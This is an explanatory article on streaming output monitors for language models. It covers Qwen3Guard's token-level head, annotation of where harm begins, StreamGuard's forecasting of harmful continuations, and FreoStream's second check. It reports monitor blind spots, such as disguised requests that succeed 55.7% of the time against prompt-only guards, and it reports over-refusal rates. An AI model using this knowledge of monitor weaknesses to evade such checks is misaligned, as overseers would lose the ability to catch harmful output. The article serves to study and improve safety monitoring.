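Qwen3Guard, which Qwen described in a technical report in October 2025, comes in a full-answer version and a streaming version. The streaming version has a small added component, called a classification head, that reads the monitor's final hidden state $h$ at each token of the answer:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{risk}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}\,h)\big).$$

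The two $W$s are learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the values, and softmax turns them into three probabilities that add up to 1, one each for the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. A second head classifies the user's request.

The label "controversial" covers content that people might judge differently depending on the setting. Qwen trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixes of safe and unsafe data, and applied the label where the two disagreed. A service for children could treat controversial text as unsafe, while a service for novelists could allow it.

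To train the answer head, Qwen had to find the token at which each unsafe answer turned harmful. Its software cut the answer after each token and applied two tests:

- Several language models continued the fragment, and the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard judged the results. At least 85% had to be unsafe or controversial.
- A large language model judged the fragment alone, with instructions not to guess what came next, and had to find it unsafe.

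The first token to pass both tests marked the onset of harm. Qwen added the second test because models sometimes continue a harmless fragment in a harmful way. This test also makes the streaming version a detector, which should flag a response only once the text written so far is harmful.

In use, the monitor is triggered only when two consecutive tokens are labelled unsafe or controversial, so a single mislabelled token does not set it off. Judging partial text is somewhat less accurate than judging full answers. On English answers, the largest model's average F1 score was 81.1% for the streaming version and 83.9% for the full-answer version.

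### Measuring delay from an uncertain start

To measure how late the monitor flags harm, the Qwen team needed people to judge when the harm began. Annotators often disagreed about the exact token, so the team asked them to mark the first sentence where the answer became unsafe or controversial. After removing answers on which the annotators disagreed, the team had 813 marked answers, plus 569 that included a model's written reasoning.

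A marked sentence gives only a range for the recognition delay. If the sentence runs from token $a$ to token $e$ and the monitor fires at token $d$, the delay is between

$$d - e \quad\text{and}\quad d - a.$$

If a sentence covers tokens 1 to 30 and the harm could begin at any of them, an alarm at token 24 has a delay of between −6 and 23 tokens. The monitor may have fired six tokens before the harm began or 23 tokens after.

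In about 86% of the 813 answers, Qwen3Guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence. Reasoning text was harder to check because it is long and loosely organised. The monitor detected harm within the first 128 tokens of reasoning text in about 67% of cases.

Where harm starts in an answer can also depend on the request. In one of Qwen's examples, a user asks how to harm themselves. The first sentence of the answer gives general facts about what causes that kind of injury, and the second gives methods. The annotators marked the second sentence as the start of harm. The first sentence would be useful advice in reply to a question about home safety, but a person who reads it alongside this request could reasonably mark it as the start instead.

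Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, reused the 813 answers with a different timing rule. They count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, because sentences often begin with neutral words. An alarm after that point is certainly late, but one that counts as on time may still have followed 20 harmful tokens.

In 91% of the answers, the sentence marked as harmful is the first one. Only about 73 answers open with a harmless sentence, so the set is a weak test of detecting harm that emerges later. Every answer in the set is also unsafe, so a monitor that stopped every answer at the second token would always be on time. The timing results therefore mean little without a separate count of false alarms.

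### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to predict whether an answer will become harmful. When an answer has just introduced the first step in building a weapon, a detector that judges only the text so far may classify it as safe because it contains no instructions yet. A model that predicts harm should give the same text a high risk score, since most continuations would be harmful.

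If $x$ is the request and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer so far, the target is the average harmfulness of possible continuations. Nobody can list them all, so the researchers estimate it from a sample:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big).$$

Here $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is one sampled continuation, and $J$ is the score from 0 to 1 that the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model, gives the completed answer. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each write four continuations, so $M=16$. If the judge gives 12 continuations a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0, the target is 0.75. Anthropic's first streaming classifier learned its forecasts from only one ending per training answer, which gives a noisier target for any single opening.

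The targets are attached to pieces of text rather than token numbers, so other developers can reuse them for models that divide text into tokens differently. A small Gemma model trained on targets prepared for Llama missed only 3.5% of the 813 answers.

StreamGuard fires when two consecutive scores exceed 0.5. Kavumba and colleagues compared it with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe. The last column shows results for harmless answers in a version of XSTest.

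| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard, 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The largest StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 answers on time than the largest Qwen3Guard and missed about 24 fewer. The number of late alarms was almost the same. So the gain on this test comes from catching answers that Qwen3Guard never flagged. The figures don't show that forecasting stopped the other answers any sooner, but the onset marks are so coarse that such an improvement would be hard to detect.

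Kavumba and colleagues also found that the monitors took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds to make a decision, while Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token and the 70B version took 99.2. On average, even the largest monitor decided before the next token appeared, so almost no more text should appear after a monitor detects harm. But running an 8B monitor beside an 8B model roughly doubles the computation, whereas the header probe in Any-Depth Alignment adds about 4% when it checks every 25 tokens.

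### The price of stopping before the harm

In an invented example, an answer about telephone scams begins with background and, after 60 tokens, turns into a script a fraudster could use. A forecaster and a detector both score the answer, and each fires after two consecutive scores above 0.5.

| Tokens | Text | Forecaster's score | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | How these scams developed | 0.10 | 0.02 |
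| 31–45 | Why people believe the callers | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 46–60 | Announcement of an example call | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 61–75 | Start of a usable script | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 76–90 | Request for bank details | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The forecaster fires at token 47, 13 tokens before the script begins. The detector fires at token 77, after the user has seen 17 harmful tokens.

Suppose that 1,000 answers reach token 47 with the same score, and that the forecast of 0.70 is accurate. Then 700 would become harmful and 300 would continue harmlessly, perhaps with advice on recognising such a call. The forecaster cuts off all 300 harmless answers. A detector that makes no mistakes cuts off none of them, but it lets through 17 harmful tokens in each of the 700 harmful answers. Raising the forecaster's threshold to 0.8 would spare most of the 300, but the forecaster would then fire at token 62, when the script has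 already begun.

A short buffer avoids this choice. If the server holds back 17 tokens, the detector also keeps harmful text from reaching the user, who waits about a fifth of a second longer at 80 tokens a second. SentGuard similarly holds back one sentence and checks it while the model writes the next. Forecasting is more useful when a service can't hold text back, or when the detector sometimes catches harm much later than the buffer allows.

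StreamGuard's own tests show the same trade-off. In one variant, Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 harm scores as the target instead of the average. Timely stops rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms on the harmless answers rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. The highest score reacts to rare outcomes: if each continuation has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 is harmful is

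$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%.$$

*FreoStream* uses prediction to prevent mistaken stops. For example, a token-level guard may block a phrase about overdosing even when the sentence is about preventing an overdose. When the first monitor flags an answer, a second copy of the monitor with extra training summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both classify it as unsafe. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the second check reduced over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 12.5%.

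However, the model keeps writing during the second check, which can be up to 1,024 tokens long. FreoStream's tests measure total running time and whether attacks succeeded, but not how many harmful tokens the model writes during that check. A service that displays text immediately could lose much of the benefit of an early alarm.

### Whether an early stop still judges the output

A forecaster that stops an answer at token 2 is in practice checking the prompt, because nearly all of its evidence comes from the request and the answer so far is perhaps only "Sure, here". By token 47 in the scam example, the answer itself provides a good deal of evidence, though it still contains nothing harmful.

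The forecast concerns what a model will write, not what the user wants, so it isn't quite a judgement of intent. A malicious request gets a low score if the models that wrote the training continuations would refuse it, while an innocent question can get a high score if answers to it tend to drift into dangerous detail. For the user, though, the effect is much the same as being judged on intent. The service has cut off an answer with no identifiably harmful sentence, and a reviewer can't tell from the transcript whether the forecast was right.

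The forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B to write them, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the 813 answers on time and flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones. With only Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The model that a service monitors may behave differently from both. If it tends to break off on its own, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, some of the answers that StreamGuard stops would have ended in a refusal.

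In doubtful cases, a service could pause the display, let the model finish its answer out of the user's sight, and pass it to a full-answer guard. The final decision would then be based on the complete answer rather than a forecast. Users would have to wait only when the forecaster flagged an answer.

Forecasting from the first few tokens of an answer is least likely to help with disguised requests, since neither the request nor a neutral opening reveals the subject. *FreoStream* compares small Qwen3Guard models on four kinds of disguised request sent to GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time with a guard that read only the prompt, and 17.2% of the time with a streaming guard of the same size that could also read the answer as GPT-4o wrote it.
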